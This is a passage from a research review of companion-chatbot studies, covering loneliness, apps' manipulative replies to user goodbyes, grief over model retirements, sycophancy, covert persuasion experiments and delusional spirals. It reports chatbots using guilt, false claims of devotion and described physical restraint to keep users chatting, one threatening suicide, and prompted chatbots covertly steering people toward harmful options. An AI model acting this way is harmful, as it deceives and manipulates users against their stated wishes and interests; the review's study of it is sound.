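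Repeated surveys can rule out the simplest form of reverse causation, in which heavy users are lonelier only because they were lonelier from the start. Researchers can also compare each person with their own average to control for anything that stays the same throughout the study, such as a difficult childhood or a lasting distrust of other people.

The equations can't rule out causes that change between surveys. Suppose someone's marriage breaks down in March. By April she is talking to a chatbot every night, and by August she is lonelier because she lost friends in the breakup. She would count in the equations as a case of chatbot use predicting loneliness. According to PsyPost, Folk and Dunn found that life events did not predict social chatbot use. This is some evidence against the explanation, although it depends on which events they asked about. People in the Aalto interviews often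 mentioned grief and breakups, which is a reason not to dismiss it.

The interval between surveys also matters. If a lonely weekend leads someone to have a long conversation with a chatbot, and that conversation leads them to cancel a dinner, surveys four months apart won't show the order of events.

### A year on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personas. About a year later, 439 of them answered again. People who had made chatbots a larger part of their daily lives at the start tended to do so a year later as well. At that point, they also used chatbots more for companionship, and told them more about themselves, than their earlier companionship use and self-disclosure alone would predict.

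Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later, after the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and later use. They found only indirect associations of −0.02 to −0.03 standard deviations, although the paper's subtitle is *Sustained AI Companionship Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction*. Early use was associated with later use, which was associated with lower well-being. People who used chatbots more at the second survey also spent less time with others in person, which was itself associated with lower well-being.

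The second survey, a year after the first, measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all at once, so the order in which they changed is unknown. Chatbot use may have kept people from their friends. Or people may have lost touch with friends during the year, become unhappy and gone to Character.AI for company. Adjusting for well-being at the start doesn't account for anything that went wrong afterwards.

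Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports on an earlier study from the same Stanford laboratory, in which users with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. People in that position may also seek more support when they feel worse, so it is again unclear whether the companions did the harm, as the headline suggests.

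The deactivation trial makes one part of the Character.AI explanation more believable, because people were randomly assigned to give up AI and those who did saw more of other people. It can't confirm the explanation, because its participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. People who ask a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet may be giving up a different kind of human contact from people who spend the evening with a chatbot playing a boyfriend, and in some cases they may be giving up none.

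The Character.AI panel kept only 37 per cent of its original members, which is a serious problem. Heavy use would look more harmful than it was if heavy users who made new friends lost interest in both the app and the survey, and less harmful if heavy users who became very unhappy stopped answering. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had given up Character.AI, and those who had used chatbots less intensively at the start were more likely to have quit. Zhang and colleagues corrected their estimates of later use for differences between people who returned and the 743 who did not. Any such correction relies on assumptions about the people who did not return, whose use and well-being a year later are unknown.

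## Companion apps in use: farewell messages and personality updates

A companion app's owner usually gains when people chat for longer, so the owner's interest can conflict with the user's when the user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues recorded how popular apps replied to goodbyes. They then randomly assigned people to receive replies of the same kind and timed how long each person stayed in the chat.

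### What the apps reply to a goodbye

The researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. A GPT model played the user for four exchanges of casual conversation, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times with each app, starting afresh each time. The paper's abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but these came from simulated users talking to real apps.

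Two people read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. A reply could suggest that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something worth staying for, imply that leaving hurt the chatbot, demand an answer, ignore the goodbye, or describe physically holding the user back. PolyBuzz used these tactics in 59 per cent of its replies, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.AI in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing, used none of them.

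Reports of the overall rate differ. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, puts it at nearly 40 per cent, and some other reports give 43 per cent. The latest version of the paper gives 37.4 per cent (374 of 1,000 replies), excluding Flourish. Across all six apps, the rate is 31 per cent.

The rate also depends on what counts as manipulative. The most common tactic, in 128 of the 374 replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" This category is debatable because a host might say something similar to a guest. Excluding it would still leave at least 246 of the 1,000 replies, about a quarter.

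In the audit, a program wrote the user's messages and each conversation lasted only a few minutes, so a user's loneliness, affection or long relationship with the app cannot explain these replies. The audit is therefore good evidence that the tactics come from the product, though months of messages from a real user might make them more or less frequent.

### How much longer people stayed

In the first experiment, 1,161 people each talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot built on GPT-4. They then had to choose one of three goodbyes to send. The researchers had randomly assigned each person either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies modelled on the audit. Participants could then leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

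| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Goodbye and take care" | 16 | 0.23 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 |
| Physical restraint: "Grabs you by the arm" | 63 | 1.59 |
| Pressure to respond: "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.46 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
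| Emotional neglect: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 | 0.93 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The paper's best-known figure, that the tactics raised engagement by up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. The ratio is so large because at least three-quarters of the people who got the neutral reply wrote nothing more. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added 82 seconds and three or four short messages. Participants did not know that the researchers would pay them for the extra minutes, so money doesn't explain the difference.

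The choice of neutral reply probably explains some of the effect, because "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, while the other replies gave people something to answer. A harmless question, such as whether they had enjoyed the chat, might also have kept some of them typing. The experiment compared the other replies only with a plain goodbye, so it can't show how much of the effect depends on guilt, false claims or pressure.

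Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with the neutral one after five or fifteen minutes of conversation. The tactic worked about equally well at both lengths, so it does not seem to require much of a bond with the chatbot.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the first experiment, participants rated how angry, curious or guilty the reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether each rating mediated the reply's effect on engagement. Anger was linked to more messages and words with every tactic, but not to more time, which suggests that angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Curiosity was linked to staying after the fear-of-missing-out reply. The researchers found no detectable mediation by guilt or expected enjoyment.

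The finding about enjoyment is the best supported, because the second experiment compared randomised groups directly. After a 15-minute chat, people who received the fear-of-missing-out reply stayed longer than those who received the neutral one, but they did not expect more enjoyment. Their expected enjoyment averaged 57 out of 100, compared with 58 in the neutral group, while their curiosity averaged 68, compared with 52.

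It is less certain that curiosity made people stay, because nobody assigned them to be curious and they rated their feelings only after the chat. The measured effect through curiosity was also small, at 6 or 7 seconds and about 0.3 messages. That is less than a tenth of the reply's total effect, if the total was as large as in the first experiment. Yet when the researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, they found signs of curiosity in every one that followed the fear-of-missing-out reply, typically a question like "Sure what is it?" People may ask that more because it is the normal response to anyone who announces one more thing than because they feel curious.

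Politeness seems to affect how people respond to the other tactics too. In the same 250 conversations, 42.8 per cent of people were polite to the chatbot and 14.8 per cent were hostile. More than half were polite after the chatbot told them that they were leaving too soon or that it existed only for them. One person answered a string of pleas with "You have been more than enough". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

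The researchers did not test politeness as a mediator, and they read no conversations from the neutral group, so we don't know how much politeness contributes. If it contributes a lot, what users bring is a habit most people have, rather than loneliness or gullibility. That habit has little effect when the chatbot says a plain goodbye. The extra minute requires both a polite person and a reply that makes leaving feel rude, so, as with Lewontin's wall, it can't be divided between them.

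### Why this is a strong case for manipulation, and what it leaves open

A user who says goodbye has stated a wish to leave, and a reply that tries to keep them talking works against that wish. Comparing it with a neutral reply shows what would have happened otherwise. In the Oxford and AISI trial, by contrast, nobody had asked the chatbot to be less warm, so its warmth didn't override a stated wish. The methods used in the farewell replies also fit the definition of manipulation. A chatbot makes a false claim when it says it exists solely for a user it met 15 minutes ago, and it applies pressure when it describes grabbing the user's arm.

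In the experiments, though, participants were following the software's instructions when they said goodbye, and some may have been happy to keep chatting. Among those who wrote back, 75.4 per cent said again that they were leaving, so most of them probably did want to leave.

The researchers did not measure harm or ask whether people slept worse, saw less of their friends or regretted the time. An extra minute with a chatbot is a trivial loss, but the same minute every night, or a reply that talks someone out of quitting an app they want to quit, could matter more. Influence can be manipulative in its means without doing measurable damage, and the studies provide evidence only of manipulative means.

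Some manipulative replies may also drive users away. In a final experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and imagined that it had happened to them on an app. Those who read the restraint or neglect replies were much more inclined to give up the app than those who read a neutral one (74 and 70 points out of 100, against 46). The fear-of-missing-out reply did not have this effect (43 points). De Freitas told Karpas that people are bad at detecting this tactic, but participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they may notice it and not mind. A later summary by De Freitas (2026), also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive an intent to manipulate.

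It is hard to say how attached users would react. The Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. A paid participant who met Jessie 15 minutes earlier has little reason to feel guilty about leaving, so the lack of an effect from guilt is almost no evidence of how attached users would react.

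Interviews with 16 people who had dated AI companions, reported in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, suggest that guilt can sway users who have formed a bond. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". Another woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. Such tactics can also backfire. When a third woman tried to break up with a Character.AI companion, it threatened to kill itself. She was frightened, the relationship ended, and she is now scared to try another. These are individual accounts with no comparison group, so they show only that such things happen.

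### Design, prompt or training

The randomised experiments show that the reply caused people to stay, but they do not show why the apps produce such replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the cause is optimisation of the model, the developers' prompts or a side effect of training, and whether the designers know.

Sometimes people clearly wrote the tactic into the product, so a language model did not need to learn it. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots* describes a catalogue by the Center for Democracy & Technology of 37 designs that work against users' interests. One companion app, Cute AI, presents users with a plea not to leave and two buttons labelled "no problem" and "still leave cruelly".

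The chatbot that threatened suicide is a different case because a Character.AI user had based it on a book character with a mental illness. The audit also tested popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and some of the possessive replies may have come from characters that someone had written to be possessive. Others may echo fiction in the training data. The company still offers the character, but calling the reply a retention strategy assumes a purpose that the audit can't detect.

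Flourish produced no such replies, so they are avoidable. But the apps differ in their models, prompts, characters and business aims, so the comparison doesn't show which part of Flourish prevents them. Outsiders who see only the finished app can't separate these causes. Someone with access to a company's system could run the same model with and without the character's instructions, and then with and without each stage of training.

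### When the company changes the companion

Companies also change a companion's personality while people are attached to it. De Freitas and colleagues examined 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two such changes, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026). In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5, which users found colder.

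The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 per cent on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also became more common, and users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20 per cent of the Replika posts about such a loss and 15 per cent of the ChatGPT ones also mentioned mental health, with words like "depressed" or "can't cope".

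A sudden personality update is a natural experiment because the users did not choose its date. The update very probably explains why the mood of a forum turned within weeks, since the users' lasting dispositions can't.

However, the figures count posts, and upset people post more. If the people behind the 13 negative posts in every hundred on the Replika forum had written four times as often, while everyone else posted at the same rate as before, the negative share would have risen to 37 per cent without anyone changing their mind. On the ChatGPT forum, negative posters would only have had to write twice as often to produce the observed rise. The update would still have caused the surge, but the surge would be weak evidence of how many users were hurt.

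A comparison group would help separate the update's effect from that of anything else that happened in the same weeks. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used one to study what happens when people take up companion apps. It matched users with similar Reddit members and subtracted the matched group's change from the users' change, a method called difference-in-differences. If posts about an app that hadn't changed had also grown more negative by 5 points in February 2023, for instance, the same subtraction would leave 20 of Replika's 25 points attributable to the update.

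OpenAI's two withdrawals of GPT-4o provide another check. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the company removed the model on 7 August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. Posting peaked around both removals and was highest around the second, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. By the second removal, according to OpenAI figures reported in *Fortune* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o daily. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) found the campaign still active in October, with one supporter asking OpenAI to release the model's weights.

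### What grief shows about a bond

Grief was only part of this protest. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first removal in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Many people were also angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice. In Wu's larger collection, 37 per cent of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o appealed to trust or the relationship, and 29 per cent appealed to users' rights. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model partly because some paying users needed more time to move their creative work.

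Where people did grieve, their grief is evidence of a bond. Distress at separation is one of the four functions of attachment, and these users wrote about it without a researcher prompting them, although people also write for effect on social media. They had become attached to something more specific than a machine that replies, since ChatGPT still answered at any hour and the newer model was more capable, yet they did not find it a substitute.

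It is harder to establish what users were reacting to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) measured whether GPT-4o's successors were colder and concluded, as its title states, that empathy was not what changed. If that is right, users were reacting to some other difference, or to knowing that a familiar model had been replaced. Researchers could test this by giving people the old and new models without saying which was which. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, describes similar dismay over a later model in November 2026, so the reaction is not limited to GPT-4o.

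How users experience the loss also depends on how they interpret it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that it matters whom people hold responsible, whether they think the change is final and how human the companion seems to them. Lai describes an earlier study of the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Users who thought their companion could move to another service tried to recreate it there, while those who thought it belonged to the app mourned it as a death.

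The updates changed the persona only after users had become attached to it, so the reactions show the effect of taking it away, not how the attachment formed. Someone who might have bonded with almost any chatbot and someone gradually won over by GPT-4o's manner could be equally inconsolable about losing it. De Freitas told Boles that nobody knows how much of the reaction comes from differences between people, such as having fewer offline friends, and that he suspects both those differences and the apps' design contribute.

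## Belief change: experiments with agreeable and covertly motivated chatbots

Belief change is harder to attribute to a chatbot than attachment is, because users often hold the belief before the conversation starts. Suppose a man thinks his sister overreacted to something he said. He describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which has only his account of it. The chatbot agrees with him, and he becomes more certain. The chatbot may have caused this, but writing his complaint in a diary might have made him just as certain.

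A chatbot can reinforce people's views, moving them further in the direction they already lean, or persuade them towards a particular position, whatever they thought before. In a group of people who disagree, reinforcement drives them further apart, while persuasion shifts them all the same way. To tell the two apart, researchers must record each person's leaning before the conversation. They also need a comparison group with the same leanings, because people may become more or less sure just by thinking for longer. Logs of real conversations about delusional beliefs have no comparison group, so researchers who study them have to rely on the order of the messages.

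### Being told that you were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how people respond when a chatbot takes their side in a dispute. They chose four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged each writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Each of 804 participants imagined having written one of the posts, then read either a reply that supported them or one that agreed with the forum. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves 2.07 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 1.34 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

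The researchers also randomly varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, which made no significant difference to either judgement. This design separates warmth from sycophancy, whereas the steering vector in the Oxford and AISI trial raised both. In this experiment, people's view of their own conduct depended on whether the reply agreed with them, though a friendly tone may matter for attachment.

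The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment in which 801 people read the replies labeled as coming from either a human or an AI. The label had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

Another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot had two versions, both running on GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite.

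| After the live conversation | Agreeing rather than disagreeing chatbot |
|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.03 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 (10% lower) |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.46 (9% higher) |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +0.43 (8% higher) |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | +0.45 (9% higher) |
| Wish to use it again for similar questions | +0.61 (13% higher) |

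These effects hardly changed when the researchers controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, but that is expected in a randomised experiment and does not show that the traits are unimportant. It is more informative to test whether the size of the effects varies with these traits. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy had more effect on people with positive attitudes to AI. It also had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, but they judged this after reading its reply, and some may have called it objective because it had convinced them. The preprint's suggestion that "anyone" can be susceptible goes beyond what an average effect can show.

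A more serious problem is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot. In the live experiment, the reported percentages imply that people rated themselves at about 5.2 after talking to the agreeing chatbot and 4.1 after talking to the disagreeing one. Participants rated themselves only after the conversation, so it is possible that they would have said 4.1 without it and the agreeing chatbot inflated their opinion of themselves. It is also possible that they would have said 5.2, in which case the agreeing chatbot changed nothing and the disagreeing one made people doubt themselves.

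The comparison is still relevant to real products, because the agreeing version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. The researchers also gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore shows roughly how users' judgements would differ if a typical chatbot took the other person's side instead. It shows less clearly which judgement would be better, because nobody in the live conversations heard from the other person, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

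### Adding a neutral chatbot

For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views afterwards than people who talked to the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who talked to the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, compared with a neutral one, did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so these results do not contradict theirs. But they suggest that much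 of the difference between the effects of an agreeing and a disagreeing chatbot may come from the disagreement.

The sycophantic chatbot affected how people saw their relationships. People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent no less time with others. The researchers had planned the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so the satisfaction finding needs to be replicated.

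Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points for those with the sycophantic one. In a mediation analysis, this narrower gap accounted for 41 per cent of the fall in satisfaction. But the researchers did not assign participants to a wider or narrower gap, so an unrelated quarrel with a friend could have both narrowed the gap and lowered satisfaction.

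If the explanation is right, users compared their friends with something the chatbot had given them, and would not have made the comparison without it. This belief change would then be neither reinforcement nor persuasion. The chatbot had instructions to support users' views, not to criticise their friends, and users made the comparison themselves.

### Asking which way people lean

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured reinforcement directly. The researchers gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest money or how much tax somebody owes. Participants first said which of two options they leaned towards. The researchers then randomly assigned them to go straight to their final choice, talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or talk first to a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their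 leaning. The conversations lasted about three minutes.

For each decision, one direction counts as "up" (sending more money, for instance) and the other as "down". The researchers estimated

choice = *a* + *b* × (leans up) + *u* × (leans up and had a chat) + *d* × (leans down and had a chat)

where each term in brackets is 1 if it is true of the person and 0 if not. The number *u* is the effect of a chat on people who leaned up, and *d* is its effect on people who leaned down. Reinforcement makes *u* positive and *d* negative, so the difference *u* − *d* measures how much further apart the chat pushes the two groups. Persuasion towards a higher choice would make both numbers positive. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

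| | Effect on people leaning up (*u*) | Effect on people leaning down (*d*) | Change in the gap (*u* − *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | −0.113 | +0.103 | −0.216 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.012 (could be chance) | +0.021 (could be chance) | −0.033 (could be chance) |

The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together instead of reinforcing their leanings. The researchers could easily have missed this if they had not asked about leanings. With equal numbers leaning each way, the two effects would have nearly canceled out, shifting the average choice by only 0.005 standard deviations.

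This happened even though, on average, 62 per cent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann think the remaining considerations included points that people had overlooked, and that these mattered more. Consistent with this, people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller on questions with a correct answer. Few researchers expected the result. Of 249 experts who predicted the outcome, 82 per cent thought a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

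With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 per cent of the considerations supported the user's leaning. Its users ended up about as polarised as people who had no chatbot, but they missed the correction that the ordinary chatbot provided. Whether sycophancy harmed them therefore depends on which of these groups they are compared with. The more sycophantic chatbot also raised users' confidence more than the ordinary one did, and improved their accuracy less.

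These decisions had little to do with people's self-image, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may be more polarising where identity or pride is at stake. They mention an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on divisive political issues, in which standard models had no effect but deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did. However, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that an AI instructed to strengthen people's political views failed to do so. When instructed to weaken them, it lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days. This difference could be partly because people already sure of their views have little room to become surer.

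The experiments also produced different results on whether users want sycophancy. Participants in the decision experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance. But when 500 people tried all three chatbots in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. People may want support when they discuss their own lives and information when they have to estimate a tax bill. They may also like some agreement but not want more than existing products already provide.

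Sycophancy has several parts, which may have different effects. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had people rate chatbots' replies and found three parts: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. Raters tended to think well of excited chatbots and badly of obsequious ones. In the decision experiment, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. A developer who removed only the flattery might therefore make a chatbot more pleasant without changing its effect on users' decisions much.

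### Chatbots that argue for a position

Researchers can test persuasion by randomly assigning the position that a chatbot argues for. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They instructed the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and it substantially moved average belief in both directions. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

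Other experiments gave the chatbot a hidden aim that could work against the user. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems about money or emotions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three chatbots. The first tried to help, the second was instructed to steer people covertly towards a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and charm.

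In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the manipulative chatbot and 12.8 per cent with the helpful one. The hidden instructions therefore accounted for about 30 percentage points, and the other 13 would probably have occurred anyway. In the financial problems, the rate was about 60 per cent with the manipulative chatbots and either 28 or 36 per cent with the helpful one (the paper gives both figures). These effects are large, but people may be easier to sway about an imaginary purchase than about spending their own money.

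Giving the chatbot a list of tactics made no detectable difference to how often people switched. The tactics may still work, because the chatbot without the list may have used similar ones anyway.

Most participants did not seem to notice the manipulation. For emotional problems, 86.4 per cent found the manipulative chatbot helpful, compared with 87.1 per cent for the genuinely helpful one. Users' approval is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot serves their interests, which matters if developers use that approval as a training signal.

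Sabour and colleagues also looked for characteristics that made people easier to manipulate. In the financial problems, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches. Unemployed people and those with more trust in AI also seemed more susceptible, but these differences could be due to chance.

### Manipulative language and changed beliefs

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 participants talk with chatbots about everyday questions they picked themselves. Some chatbots had a hidden harmful aim, such as encouraging emotional dependence or unnecessary spending. Others had a hidden benign aim, such as encouraging people to seek support offline, and some had no hidden aim. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement related to the aim.

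Chatbots with a harmful aim moved people's ratings about 10 points in the intended direction. Chatbots with a benign aim did not significantly move ratings in the intended direction, and those with no hidden aim moved them by 1.4 points on average. Giving the chatbot details of the user's personality, values and background made no significant difference.

The paper concludes that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends. But Shen and colleagues also suggest that people may already have agreed with the benign positions, so their beliefs had little room to change. If so, the difference came from users' starting beliefs, not from harmful aims being more persuasive in themselves. Researchers could test this by comparing people who began equally far from the position their chatbot promoted.

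Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation in text could predict how much people's beliefs had changed. None correlated well with the changes. A guilt trip counts as manipulative even if the user ignores it, while a calm recommendation may escape detection and still change someone's mind. The methods can still be useful for measuring how a chatbot behaves, but their scores don't measure how much it influences people.

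Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the belief change itself. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.38 to 0.46, depending on the model, so the predictions accounted for roughly 15 to 21 per cent of the variance. Even this may overstate how much can be learned from a transcript, because the models also had each person's initial rating. That rating helps predict the change, since someone who starts at 95, for example, can hardly go up. Comparing these results with predictions from the initial rating alone would show how much the conversation adds.

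### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot can also behave manipulatively and have almost no effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

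Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The chatbot argued against each person's prior view, so both figures measure persuasion rather than reinforcement.

This does not show that open argument is more persuasive than covert argument. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for users to mention it. Suppose the subject came up with only one user in ten, and each of those users moved by 0.34 standard deviations. The average effect across all users would be 0.034, even though the covert arguments worked almost as well as the open conversation on the users who encountered them. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect may have had less time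 to fade.

The trial does show how much influence depends on what users choose to talk about. Velez and colleagues argue that experiments with assigned conversations probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force people to sit through an argument. AI can be very persuasive in such conversations, and its opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) included four world debating champions. Velez and colleagues' reasoning is convincing for a policy that people seldom discuss, but less reassuring for subjects that users raise every day, such as a troubled marriage or their relationship with the chatbot itself.

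To find out whether secrecy makes an argument more effective, researchers have to keep the chatbot's task the same and vary what users know about it. *Just the Facts* (2026) did this with chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories. Telling people the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. The effect depended much more on whether the chatbot could use facts and reasoned counterarguments.

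*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a different result on 60 British policy issues. People were less persuaded if they first saw a statement of the chatbot's persuasive aim together with its exact instructions, while a simple label had little effect. Reading the instructions may put people on guard where a general warning does not. People may also find it easier to resist an argument about policy than a factual case against a conspiracy theory.

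Researchers therefore need separate evidence that a chatbot behaves manipulatively and that it has a large effect. The chatbot in the eight-week trial concealed its purpose and worked against users' stated views, but barely changed those views. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, by contrast, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a very large effect from honest arguments. They had 50 data analysts evaluate a policy with the help of an AI agent. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts did not know about the coin flip, but the agent made the best honest case it could for its option.

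The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Since both options were reasonable, some analysts may have seen no point in arguing. Afterwards, more than half said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

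## Who leads whom: turn-by-turn analysis of delusional conversations

Researchers can assign people to an agreeable chatbot for three weeks, but it would be unethical to try to make anyone delusional, so they study the most severe changes of belief through logs that users kept of their own conversations. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. In a "delusional spiral", a user becomes convinced over a long series of conversations that, for example, the chatbot is conscious or that the two of them have overturned physics. The order of the messages is some evidence of whether the user or the chatbot was leading.

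### The logs of 19 people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations between chatbots and 19 people. Some had answered a survey for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group. One participant died by suicide. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o. About half the participants discussed pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether AI is sentient.

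In the conversations described in Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), the user usually presents a strange or grandiose idea and the chatbot affirms it. In two less clear-cut logs, the user raised the subject and the chatbot supplied the false idea. One user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, and the chatbot came up with a physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which they then developed together. Another user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, based on a chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics.

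There were too many messages to label by hand, so Moore and colleagues described 28 features, such as "the user expresses romantic interest", and used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label the messages that showed them. Gemini scored each message from 0 to 10 for each feature, using the three preceding messages as context. The researchers then checked 20 messages for each label, 560 in all. Gemini's labels matched the majority view of three human raters 77.9 per cent of the time. Most of the errors came from labelling too freely, as Gemini applied 116 labels that the raters rejected and missed only 8.

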